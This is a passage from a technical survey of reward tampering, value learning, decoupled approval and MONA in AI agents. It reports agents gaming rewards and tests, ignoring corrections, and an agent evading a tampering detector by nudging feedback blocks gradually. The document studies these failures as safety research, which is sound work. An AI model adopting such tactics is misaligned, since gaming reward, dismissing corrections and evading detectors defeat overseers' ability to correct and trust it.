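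*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also deals with long sequences of actions. It extends AIXI, an idealised reinforcement learner, to a wide class of utility functions, but the agent is given its utility function and doesn't learn it from reward.

Agents that plan over many steps usually have to approximate, and approximation can bring back the motive to interfere with later choices. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on Dewey's pool of candidate utility functions, gives the example of a hedonist who cares only about the next three years. He takes out a loan due after those three years and plans to spend it all on pleasure. In two years, though, he will care about the three years that follow and will start worrying about the debt. So his best plan now includes making sure his later self doesn't worry. An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead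 has the same reason to tamper with its later self, even if its beliefs about utility satisfy the conservation principle.

An honest agent can also fail the corruption test. Suppose people will give their feedback whatever the agent does, and the agent's world model already predicts what they will say. Every plan then moves the predictor's belief in a foreseeable direction, so no plan passes. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the predictor's expected later belief with what it would come to believe if the agent followed some default policy, instead of with its present belief.

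## Reward functions the agent cannot influence

Current-reward-function optimisation gives the agent a copy of its principal's current preferences and uses it to score every plan. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes this as a way around the "easy problem of wireheading" (wireheading is an older name for reward tampering). But the copy includes no method for correcting its errors. If it is wrong, the agent needs something more like a pointer, a way of referring to what the principal wants that stays accurate as the agent learns.

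Demski calls this the hard problem. The agent needs a definition of how much a person likes a plan, and in his view such definitions are usually open to manipulation. Suppose people label examples of bridge-building for a system that has a good world model, and the system learns which states of that model count as success. Playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera would no longer count as success. But the system might learn that "building a bridge" means "being a situation that people labelled as bridge-building". This reading fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and more examples can't rule it out, because nobody can label the same example both ways. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, but they could only answer if the system could explain its model in terms they understand.

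A partial answer is to have the agent learn its reward function by a process that its own actions cannot steer.

### Rigging and influencing

Armstrong observed in 2015 that learning values differs from learning facts because the learner already has values, and these affect whether it wants to learn new ones. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when the difference causes trouble. They study an agent that learns its reward function while already acting on it. A learning process is any rule that takes the complete history h of an episode, meaning all the agent's actions and observations, and gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h). The agent values a history at

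Σ P(R | h) × R(h), summed over the candidates.

The agent's actions are part of h, so they can affect both how well it scores and what it is scored on.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor one pays 1. Two properties matter:

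- **Unriggable.** The reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows, and this holds at every point in the episode.
- **Uninfluenceable.** Facts about the world fix the reward function, or at least the probability of each candidate, and the history serves only as evidence about those facts. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over the environments μ that the agent might be in.

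Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Whether the child's process has either property depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Unriggable? | Uninfluenceable? |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | yes | yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | yes | no |
| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | no | no |

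If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals which world the child is in. In the last row, the child's career depends on which parent the child chooses to ask.

In the middle row, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child cannot shift the average by choosing whom to ask. Even so, no fact about the world fixes the right career. Suppose one did, and take the world where the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor. If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of banking without knowing what the father would say, so banking must be right in that world. If it asks the father instead, the same argument shows that medicine must be right there, which is a contradiction.

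### What goes wrong in each case

A rigged process can make an agent choose an option that is worse under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses 1 point under both reward functions. The agent still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 it would get as a doctor. But if it had asked the father, becoming a banker would have scored 10 instead of 9 under the banker function, and becoming a doctor would have scored 1 instead of 0 under the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice with certainty. They also prove that any riggable process will lead to one if the candidate reward functions are replaced with suitable others.

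An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions but not the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The same loophole allowed a sign-reversing sensor to pass the consistency constraint of value reinforcement learning.

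As a partial converse, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function, and hence the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments. But the reward functions in that uninfluenceable process can be strange. In the match that Armstrong and colleagues construct for the middle row of the table, the "true" reward function when both parents say banker is 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The theorem also covers the chess agent, so some uninfluenceable process would also have it losing on purpose. A target the agent cannot influence can still be a bad one, so the designer still has to choose the right facts for the agent to learn about.

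### Feedback as evidence

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to build an uninfluenceable process. The more obvious is direct learning, in which the agent maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* is the principal's intended settings. The agent can't change Θ*, but it doesn't know Θ* either, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities on the data the user provides. A well-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In it, a machine tries to help a person while working out what the person wants.

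Value reinforcement learning also treats feedback as evidence, but it assumes every observed reward is accurate and needs a constraint to stop the agent from exploiting this. A direct learner instead models how feedback arises. If its model is right, it infers nothing about Θ* from a sensor it has jammed.

In the causal influence diagram, every path from the user's data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions. The only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is therefore to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This result needs counterparts of the earlier assumptions: the data affect the world only through the agent, rewards don't depend on the data, and the data carry no other useful information about what will happen next.

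On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner that trusts the user visits the user as soon as possible and then pursues the right objects. Suppose it has time to deliver one object, which will be scored for ten steps, and each step of detour to the user removes one of the ten. The wanted object scores 1 per step and the unwanted one −1, and the agent thinks the principal is 80% likely to want rocks and 20% likely to want diamonds. If it doesn't visit the user, it delivers a rock and expects 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6. If it does, it delivers the right object and gets 10 minus the length of the detour, so it will visit if the detour is shorter than four steps. A TI-considering agent would take a detour to avoid the user, and a TI-ignoring agent would not take a detour either to meet the user or to avoid them.

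A programmer can accidentally lose this behaviour by computing a best guess of Θ* from the data so far and scoring simulated futures with that guess. Everitt and colleagues warn that this is tempting but produces a TI-ignoring agent. The agent instead has to score each simulated future using what it would have learned by experiencing it.

### Corrections that the agent dismisses

The agent's willingness to ask depends on its starting beliefs. If it were 99% sure that the principal wanted rocks, it would expect a reward of 9.8 without asking and would not take even one extra step to ask.

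Its beliefs about the user matter just as much. Return to the agent that is 80% sure about rocks, and suppose it believes that the user's word is right only 70% of the time. When the user says "diamonds", the probability of diamonds rises from 0.2 to

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.37,

and the agent goes on delivering rocks. It will change course only if it thinks the user is right more than 80% of the time. Below that level, nothing the user could say would alter its choice, so it has no reason to visit.

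Everitt and colleagues accept that an agent loses nothing by ignoring an update that really is wrong, citing *Should robots be obedient?* (Milli and colleagues, 2017). But an agent with a mistaken model of the user may misjudge which updates are wrong, for which they cite *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018; CIRL is the cooperative model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues). When the agent ignores an update, the principal sees it receive a correction and continue as before.

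The agent cannot repair that model from experience because it never observes Θ* or the rewards that Θ* implies, so it cannot check people's feedback against their true preferences. The designer has to supply both the starting probabilities and the rule that links preferences to feedback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the rule from the assumption that the user acts roughly rationally, choosing better actions more often than worse ones. But that assumption doesn't hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. If the agent garbles the user's message, a learner that assumes rough rationality will treat the garbled message as the user's considered choice. Direct learning therefore prevents tampering only to the extent that the designer's model of feedback accounts for it.

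### What the reward function would have been

The other construction does not require such an account. Armstrong and colleagues introduce it with the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its target. If the instruction refers to the reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If it refers to the one the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again cannot influence its target. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

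A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by picking a default policy that the agent cannot optimise. For each environment, the agent works out which histories this policy would have produced and which reward functions the learning process would have given for them. It can then follow any policy, but it scores the outcomes with those reward functions.

Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent on a small grid based on the career example. The money is one step north of the agent, the stethoscope one step south, the father one step west, and the mother two steps east. Each turn reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody stays undecided between the two reward functions. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats the career she would name as the right one. The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times with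 Q-learning.

| Answers the parents would give | Standard agent's best plan | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
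| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to hear the mother's answer. It already knows what she will say, but it adopts the banker reward function only after she says it. In the next row, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids hearing their answers.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by construction, because the mother's answer defines the correct career. If the default policy had been to ask the father, the standard agent's behaviour in the third row would have been right. The experiment does show that the standard agent's own score can hide the failure. In the third row, that agent expects more than the counterfactual agent does but gets less than half of what it expects.

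The counterfactual agent has no incentive to influence the mother's answer, but it can gain little by asking her. When all four combinations are equally likely, asking is worth 5.0 and going straight for the money is worth 4.9. If she stood one square further away, the trip would take two more turns, asking would be worth 4.8, and this agent would skip the question too.

### The choice of safe policy

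Everitt and colleagues apply the construction to the rocks-and-diamonds board. Under the safe policy, the agent goes to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the weights can predict that this policy would have led to weights of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. It therefore pursues diamonds, whatever happens to the actual weights. The only instrumental goal the agent may have for the actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one.

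This agent can learn how updates arise by watching them, provided that the causes work the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. The designer doesn't need to supply a theory of how preferences turn into feedback, but does need to choose the safe policy carefully. If the safe policy were to stand still on the starting tile, the agent in the imagined world would never meet the user, and the weights would stay wrong. A counterfactual agent would then deliver rocks for the whole episode and treat any real correction as irrelevant, even though standing still sounds safer than walking about.

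Even if the policy is well chosen, the agent may ignore an update that the user would not have made in the imagined world, such as a correction prompted by the agent's own conduct. If the user changes the weights after seeing the agent wedge a rock into a doorway, the agent can reason that under the safe policy there would have been no rock in the doorway and the user would not have changed the weights.

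### The incentive that remains

Both constructions give the agent an incentive to learn more about its target, which is usually good. An agent that expects to learn more can delay actions it cannot undo. A TI-ignoring agent would push a rock into a corner just before a correction, whereas a direct learner with real doubt about the rocks would go to the user first.

But the same motive could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force, an example from Everitt and colleagues. The result that the agent will not try to influence *which* reward function it infers doesn't cover how it speeds up the inference. A direct learner would hold back only to the extent that the reward functions it considers likely already count harsh questioning as bad, and early on it may be unsure whether such questioning is bad. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues rate the guarantee as somewhat weaker than the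 one for TI-ignoring agents. Both constructions can also take a lot of computation.

### Learning that the principal can switch off

A principal who sees an uninfluenceable learner dismissing corrections, or pressing too hard for answers, will want to change how it learns, but doing so conflicts with uninfluenceability. Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, "it will almost certainly be riggable". They conclude that designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what words such as "asking" and "parent" refer to, which is Demski's problem again.

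Everitt and colleagues propose a way for the user to keep the option of changing the learning process. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. It plans for what the current process will teach it but has no reason to prevent or cause a change of process. If the learning causes problems, the user can install a process that always outputs the current implemented reward function. The agent is then an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, and the user can correct it by changing that function directly.

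They describe this combination in one paragraph, without an algorithm or an experiment. It answers the most serious objection to direct learning, because the principal can now correct a wrong model of the user. But the TI-ignoring agent's weakness remains, and now applies to the learning process instead of the reward function. An agent with no incentive to stop its principal from replacing the learning process also has no incentive to stop a stranger, who would then control every reward function the agent learns from then on.

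## Decoupled approval

The designs described so far require the agent either to predict future states and score them with a reward function it knows, or to infer what its principal wants from a model of how people give feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that leaves the agent an ordinary reinforcement learner and changes only the feedback it learns from. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It performs one, receives a rating of the other, and updates its policy using only that rating.

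The rating is an approval, a judgement of how good an action is that takes its expected consequences into account. Learning from approval removes the agent's reason to set up a chance to tamper later. Under certain assumptions, rating an action other than the one the agent performed removes the gain from tampering now.

### Rating actions instead of outcomes

In 2008, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method that trains an agent on a person's approval of its actions. In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals of their own. An approval-directed agent estimates how a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. It relies on the overseer's foresight instead of its own, so an approval-directed chess player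 will pass over a brilliant move that its overseer would rate as a blunder.

Christiano accepted this drawback because an approval-directed agent has no long-term goal to protect, whereas an agent with a mistaken goal has a motive to hide the mistake from people who could correct it. If the overseer changes their mind, the ratings change and the agent follows them. It resists correction only if the overseer approves of resisting. The remaining danger is that an overseer may rate an action highly without understanding it, and an agent that looks for high ratings may find such actions.

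Uesato and colleagues write δ(s, a) for the approval of action a in state s, with higher values for actions the person prefers in that state. The agent learns with a discount factor of 0, so it picks the action with the highest approval at the current step and ignores approval at later steps. The theory assumes that the person knows the environment well enough for this short-sighted rule to give the best long-run result.

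### Why the agent does not add approval up

If an agent added up approval over time, as a standard learner does with reward, it would count the same expected consequences repeatedly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. They distinguish a state's reward, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which includes what it is likely to lead to.

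Their example has three states:

- The common state pays 0. Trying to move on from it succeeds only with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental state costs 1. From there the agent can stay or move on.
- The terminal goal pays a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

An agent that always tries to move on earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, that is 0.97. The worst policy is to stay in the instrumental state forever, which earns −1 per step.

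Now suppose an approver rates each action in this example by its long-run value, counting a move from the common state as 0.

| State | Action | Reward | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | stay | 0 | −1.0 |
| Common | move | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | stay | −1 | 95.1 |
| Instrumental | move | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | return | 100 | 99.0 |

These ratings are correct. An agent that takes the best-rated action in each state always moves on and earns a true reward of 0.97 per step. An agent that maximizes the sum of the ratings stays in the instrumental state, which is the worst available policy by the true reward. It collects a rating of 95.1 per step there, but would collect only 1.9 per step by going round the whole circuit, because it would spend most of its time in the common state.

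Much less confusion can cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that if a reward function mixes in even a small fixed share of value, the policy that maximizes it is the worst one under the true reward, provided that M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture of 97% reward and 3% value is enough to keep the agent in the instrumental state.

People tend to take value into account in their judgements even when nobody asks them to. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a person comparing two routes across a grid, neither of which reaches the treasure. A real person would choose the route that heads towards the treasure, but the usual method for learning a reward function from such comparisons assumes that people add up the rewards along each route, which would make them indifferent here. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare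 single steps by value, and the method has unlimited data linking all the states, the reward function it learns is the value function plus a constant.

In 2018, researchers training agents on Atari games with learned reward functions ran into the problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. If it is rewarded when a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, since a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the same failure wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit.

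One way to add up approval safely across steps is to score the best action in every state exactly 0 and every other action lower. No total can then exceed 0, and the agent reaches 0 only by always choosing the best action. But Marklund and colleagues report that agents did poorly in experiments where the learned scores only approximated this scale. An agent that considers one step at a time does not need this scale because it only compares actions within the same state.

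The short horizon also limits tampering. An agent that maximizes only the current step's approval gains nothing by walking across a room to reach the mechanism that delivers its feedback. But if it is already next to the mechanism, and one push would raise the rating it is about to receive, it still gains by pushing.

### Feedback about an action the agent did not perform

An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it has performed, so if that action corrupts the feedback, the agent never gets an accurate judgement of it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formally models agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. Traditional methods did badly in this model, even under strong simplifying assumptions. Richer data helped, and could sometimes fully overcome corruption from systematic sensor errors. Decoupling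 comes from one such source of data, feedback on states other than the one the agent is in.

Uesato and colleagues explain their own version by comparing it with a slower procedure, in which the agent describes each action it is considering and a supervisor rates it before the agent acts. A tampering action then gets an uncorrupted rating, because the tampering has not happened yet. But this is impractical, because the supervisor would have to keep pace with every step.

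Decoupled approval replaces the delay with a random draw. The agent draws two actions from the same policy, performs one and asks the supervisor about the other, so the questions are mostly about actions it is likely to take. The action it asks about has no effect on whether the answer is corrupted, and the supervisor can answer after the agent has acted. Uesato and colleagues regard current-reward-function optimisation as another kind of decoupling, because the agent tests its plans in a learned model instead of in the world.

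### Why the corruption cancels

One step of the method runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent draws an action a and a query k independently from its policy π.
2. It performs a, and the world moves to state s′.
3. The person's approval of the query is δ(s, k). The agent receives d = δ(s, k) + c, where c is the corruption present in s′.
4. The agent changes its policy settings θ by α × d × ∇ log π(k | s).

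Here α sets the size of the change, and ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move θ to make k more likely. A high rating therefore makes the queried action more common. The standard policy-gradient method differs only in that k and a are always the same action.

The theory assumes that c does not depend on the query, though it may depend on the state s′ and therefore on the action the agent performed. Pressing a button that adds a fixed amount to the next score would satisfy this assumption.

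Under that assumption, the average update is

E[(δ + c) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent drew a and k independently. The second of these factors is

Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0, with each sum taken over k.

The corruption term vanishes because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so a policy cannot make all of them more likely at once. The remaining term, E[δ × ∇ log π(k)], is the average update the agent would have made without corruption.

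For example, an agent can work, which has an approval of 1, or tamper, which has an approval of 0 and adds 10 to whatever feedback it receives.

| Action performed | Action rated | Approval | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 | 1 |
| work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| tamper | work | 1 | 11 |
| tamper | tamper | 0 | 10 |

Ordinary approval learning always rates the action performed, so only the first and last rows occur. Working is rated 1 and tampering 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupling, all four rows occur. If the policy tampers with probability p, the average rating is (1 − p) × 1 + p × 11 = 1 + 10p for working and 10p for tampering, so working is rated 1 higher whatever p is. Even if the agent tampers nine times out of ten, working averages 10 and tampering 9, so the agent moves back towards working.

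The approver in this case does not have to know that tampering corrupts the feedback. It rates tampering at 0 because tampering gets no work done. This matters because a person can hardly anticipate every way a capable agent might interfere with its ratings.

The result holds only on average. At p = 0.5, the corruption jumps between 0 and 10 from step to step, while the agent has to detect a difference of only 1, so it needs many steps to find the right direction. Uesato and colleagues also prove that the average update never lowers expected approval for one simple kind of policy, a mixture of two fixed strategies. For neural networks, they do not prove that learning ends at the best policy.

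### When the corruption depends on the question

The guarantee depends on tampering adding the same amount to every rating. The table shows what happens in the same example when tampering changes the feedback in other ways.

| Effect of tampering | Average feedback for working | Average feedback for tampering | Working stays ahead if |
|---|---|---|---|
| adds 10 to any rating | 1 + 10p | 10p | always |
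| replaces any rating with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | p is below 1 |
| reverses the sign of any rating | 1 − 2p | 0 | p is below 0.5 |
| adds 10 only to ratings of tampering | 1 | 10p | p is below 0.1 |

Jamming the feedback signal slows learning but doesn't reverse it, as long as the agent sometimes works. If the feedback were constant whatever the agent did, the agent couldn't learn anything from it.

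The last row is the serious case. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising because they raise the feedback on questions about themselves in particular. For example, an assistant might send its user a persuasive message about how helpful persuasive messages are. The user then rates persuasive messages highly, while their opinion of the assistant's other actions stays the same.

In that row, training makes tampering rarer if the policy starts below p = 0.1. If it starts above, training makes tampering more common, which raises tampering's average rating further. The threshold is the gap in true approval divided by the size of the corruption, so more effective tampering lowers it. If tampering added 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to 0.001.

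Uesato and colleagues accept that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that a weaker guarantee would hold with high probability if self-aggrandising actions were rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to later work. A designer who relied on this weaker guarantee would need an agent that hardly ever tampers when training starts.

### Deriving the objective from the updates

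In the Q-learning version of the method, two independent draws are sometimes not enough. The agent keeps an estimate of the approval of each action in each state, and moves the estimate for the queried action towards the feedback it receives. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random.

Suppose tampering adds 10 to any rating, as in the example, and the agent's estimates currently favour tampering. Both draws then usually come out as "tamper", and the estimate for tampering settles near 10. Occasionally the agent asks about work while it tampers, receives 11, and raises its estimate for work a little. Once that estimate passes 10, both draws usually come out as "work", so the corruption stops and the feedback for work falls to 1. The estimate for work then drops sharply, and the agent goes back to tampering. When Uesato and colleagues simulated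 a case with these numbers, the estimates favoured tampering on almost every step.

At each step, work still had higher average feedback than tampering. The problem arises over time, because the agent mostly asks about tampering during the periods when it also tampers. Its changing policy affects both what it asks about and whether the feedback is corrupted, which statisticians call confounding.

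Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of asking that question. If the agent asks about tampering 95% of the time and about work 5% of the time, an answer about work counts 19 times as much as one about tampering. On average, the corruption then shifts both estimates equally, and the difference between them converges to the true difference in approval.

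They ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent's estimates favoured working more than 80% of the time. This happened in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it and none with ordinary approval learning. The policy-gradient version, which needs no correction, passed the same test in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the agent started out so inclined to tamper that it rarely tried anything else.

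The corrected and uncorrected versions had the same approver, the same feedback and the same two independent draws, yet they learned different behaviour. Uesato and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's real objective cannot be determined from the feedback function alone, and that an analyst has to derive it from the algorithm's updates. They ask whether the average update at each step raises true approval, and whether the policy the algorithm settles on has the highest true approval.

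This qualifies the method of causal influence diagrams, which assumes that the agent maximises a given quantity. The uncorrected Q-learner tampers, even though a diagram of it would have no arrow from the queried action to the corruption and might lead a reader to conclude that it has no incentive to tamper. Many large systems are more complicated still, with several training objectives at once, for example, or a second optimiser that adjusts the first. Uesato and colleagues think that diagrams are useful for finding good designs, and that researchers should then check the diagrams' assumptions by analysing the updates.

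### Feedback in movable blocks

To test the method on neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab has no secure channel for feedback. A program writes each rating into the world as the distance between two blocks, and the agent learns from whatever distance it finds there. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one of them corrupts the next rating, and moving the other corrupts all the ratings that follow.

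In the main task, the agent collects apples in a room. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, worth 10, lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the rating the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

The approval agents came in pairs. One agent in each pair received ratings of its own actions, and the other received ratings of a separately drawn action. A reference agent received the true reward through a secure channel. The standard agent learned from the reward shown by the blocks and added it up over time.

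| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

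The reference agent gains nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate.

Switching to approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement over the standard agent. The ordinary approval agents did not seek out the blocks, but they tampered when a block lay on their way to the apples. One gathered apples until it came to a block, threw the block to get a high rating, then went back to gathering apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering, cutting it from 18% to 6% for the policy-gradient agents and from 26% to 12% for the Q-learning agents.

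Each result averages only two training runs, with 5,000 test episodes per agent. The two runs differed by less than 3 percentage points in tampering and less than 1 point in return. The drop in tampering from 18% to 6% is therefore probably real, while the gain in return from 13.4 to 13.7 could be chance. The standard agent's tampering rate varied more, by 20 percentage points across three runs, but the gap between 78% and 6% is much larger than that variation.

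The proofs assume that corruption adds a fixed amount to every rating. REALab violates this assumption because an agent can do much more than that to a pair of blocks. Uesato and colleagues also tested the agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments that satisfy the assumption, each with 10 states, 4 actions and corruptions larger than the rewards. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

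Decoupling added little when the approver already penalised tampering. In a second 3D task, where the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, the researchers trained the approver to do this using privileged access to both the true and the corrupted reward. Every approval agent, decoupled or not, then tampered in at most 3% of episodes, while the standard agent tampered in 68%.

The detector in the table was a more direct remedy. The researchers trained a neural network on labelled episodes to recognise tampering, subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode when that probability passed 50%. When tested beforehand on a standard agent it had never seen, the detector caught every episode with tampering.

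The agent that trained against the detector learned to evade it. It spun between the two blocks and shifted each a little at a time, instead of moving one straight to where it wanted it. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining detectors with decoupled approval, so that an agent gains nothing from tampering that the detector misses. A developer could also use a detector only to decide whether to release a system, but that fails if the agent learns to evade detection during training, because the tampering then seems to disappear and the developer concludes that the problem is solved.

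### Who supplies the approval

These experiments used a neural network instead of a person as the approver. The network came from the reference agent, which had already learned the task from secure rewards. It scored each queried action by its estimate of the action's long-run return, minus the average estimate over all the actions. The approval agents therefore learned from a network already trained to collect the apples, while the standard agent had to learn this on its own. This favors approval in the comparison with standard learning. The comparison between decoupled and ordinary approval is fair, since both used the same network.

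The experiments also used more feedback than a person could give. Each approval agent trained for about 100 million steps, with a rating at every step. Someone giving one rating a second would need more than three years without a break, although many of the agents stopped improving long before the end. Uesato and colleagues point to other researchers' agents that learned an Atari bowling game and simple *Minecraft* levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, with help from unrated experience. Those agents did not use decoupling.

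Decoupling makes each rating harder to give, because the supervisor has to judge an action that nobody performed by imagining what it would have led to. The supervisor also has to decide how skilled to assume the agent will be afterwards. The simulated approver rated each action as if the best possible play would follow. A supervisor who does that may approve of a narrow shortcut that an expert could finish safely but a clumsy agent would fall off. Ratings that matched the agent's actual skill would have to change as it learned, which Uesato and colleagues think people may find unnatural.

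Larger actions would be easier to rate. More people can judge whether a robot should go to the kitchen than whether it should apply slightly more force to its left wheel. But a single large action can include a long series of small ones, so an instruction that looks sensible may lead to tampering. A short horizon then gives much less protection, because the agent can tamper without planning several actions ahead. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect decoupling to matter more as actions get larger.

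A supervisor could wait to see an action's outcome before rating it, instead of predicting the outcome. But the more the rating depends on the outcome, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. *MONA* (2025) examines this trade-off in the design of approval for agents such as language models.

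## Step-by-step approval in language-model training

Language models increasingly work over several turns, and often only the last turn shows whether the work succeeded. Ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning passes the final reward back to every earlier turn, so a model can earn reward in an early turn by making the last one easier to score, whether or not that helps with the task. *MONA*, by a team at Google DeepMind, presents a training method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, that stops the final reward from reaching earlier turns. The model learns from one step at a time, and an overseer judges each step by forecasting how useful it will be.

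The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an undesired strategy gets high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. It does not address single-step hacking, such as telling users what they want to hear. In a post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, three of its designers, justify this limit by assuming that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that single-step hacks usually do less harm.

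### Today's reward plus a forecast

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a with the highest value of

r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], summed over j = i+1, …, T,

where T is the last step and γ the discount factor. MONA replaces the sum over later steps with one number that the overseer gives straight away:

r(sᵢ, a) + A(sᵢ, a).

A is the approval, which here covers only the action's effect on the rest of the task. At intermediate steps r is often 0, so most of the training signal comes from the approval.

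In the causal influence diagram for MONA's objective, paths from an action lead only to its immediate result, reward and approval, whereas in the diagram for ordinary training they continue to every later state and reward. As in ordinary approval learning, the short horizon removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later but not the incentive to influence the current rating, because MONA rates the action that the agent performed.

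The overseer can take as long as it likes to rate an action, but it must not base the rating on what happened afterward. It can commission research, consult another model or ask the agent to explain itself, though explanations give the agent more room for single-step hacking.

### Tests that are easy to pass

The team compared the two objectives in three settings. In each setting, both agents received the same feedback at every step, and their training differed only in whether it credited later rewards to earlier steps.

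In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem and works in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code. A second copy of the model grades the tests for validity and correctness but is not instructed to check how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. This imitates a developer who cannot check the work independently and relies partly on the AI to evaluate it.

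Suppose the agent's code would pass six out of ten thorough tests, earning 0.6 before the length penalty. If the agent had instead written ten correct but trivial tests, a one-line program could earn 1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with that gain. Over ten runs, the ordinarily trained agents learned to write such tests. In one example, the problem was to collapse repeated elements in a list. The tests used an empty list as input, and the code always returned an empty list. These agents got more observed reward than the MONA agents but did worse on separate tests that neither group had seen.

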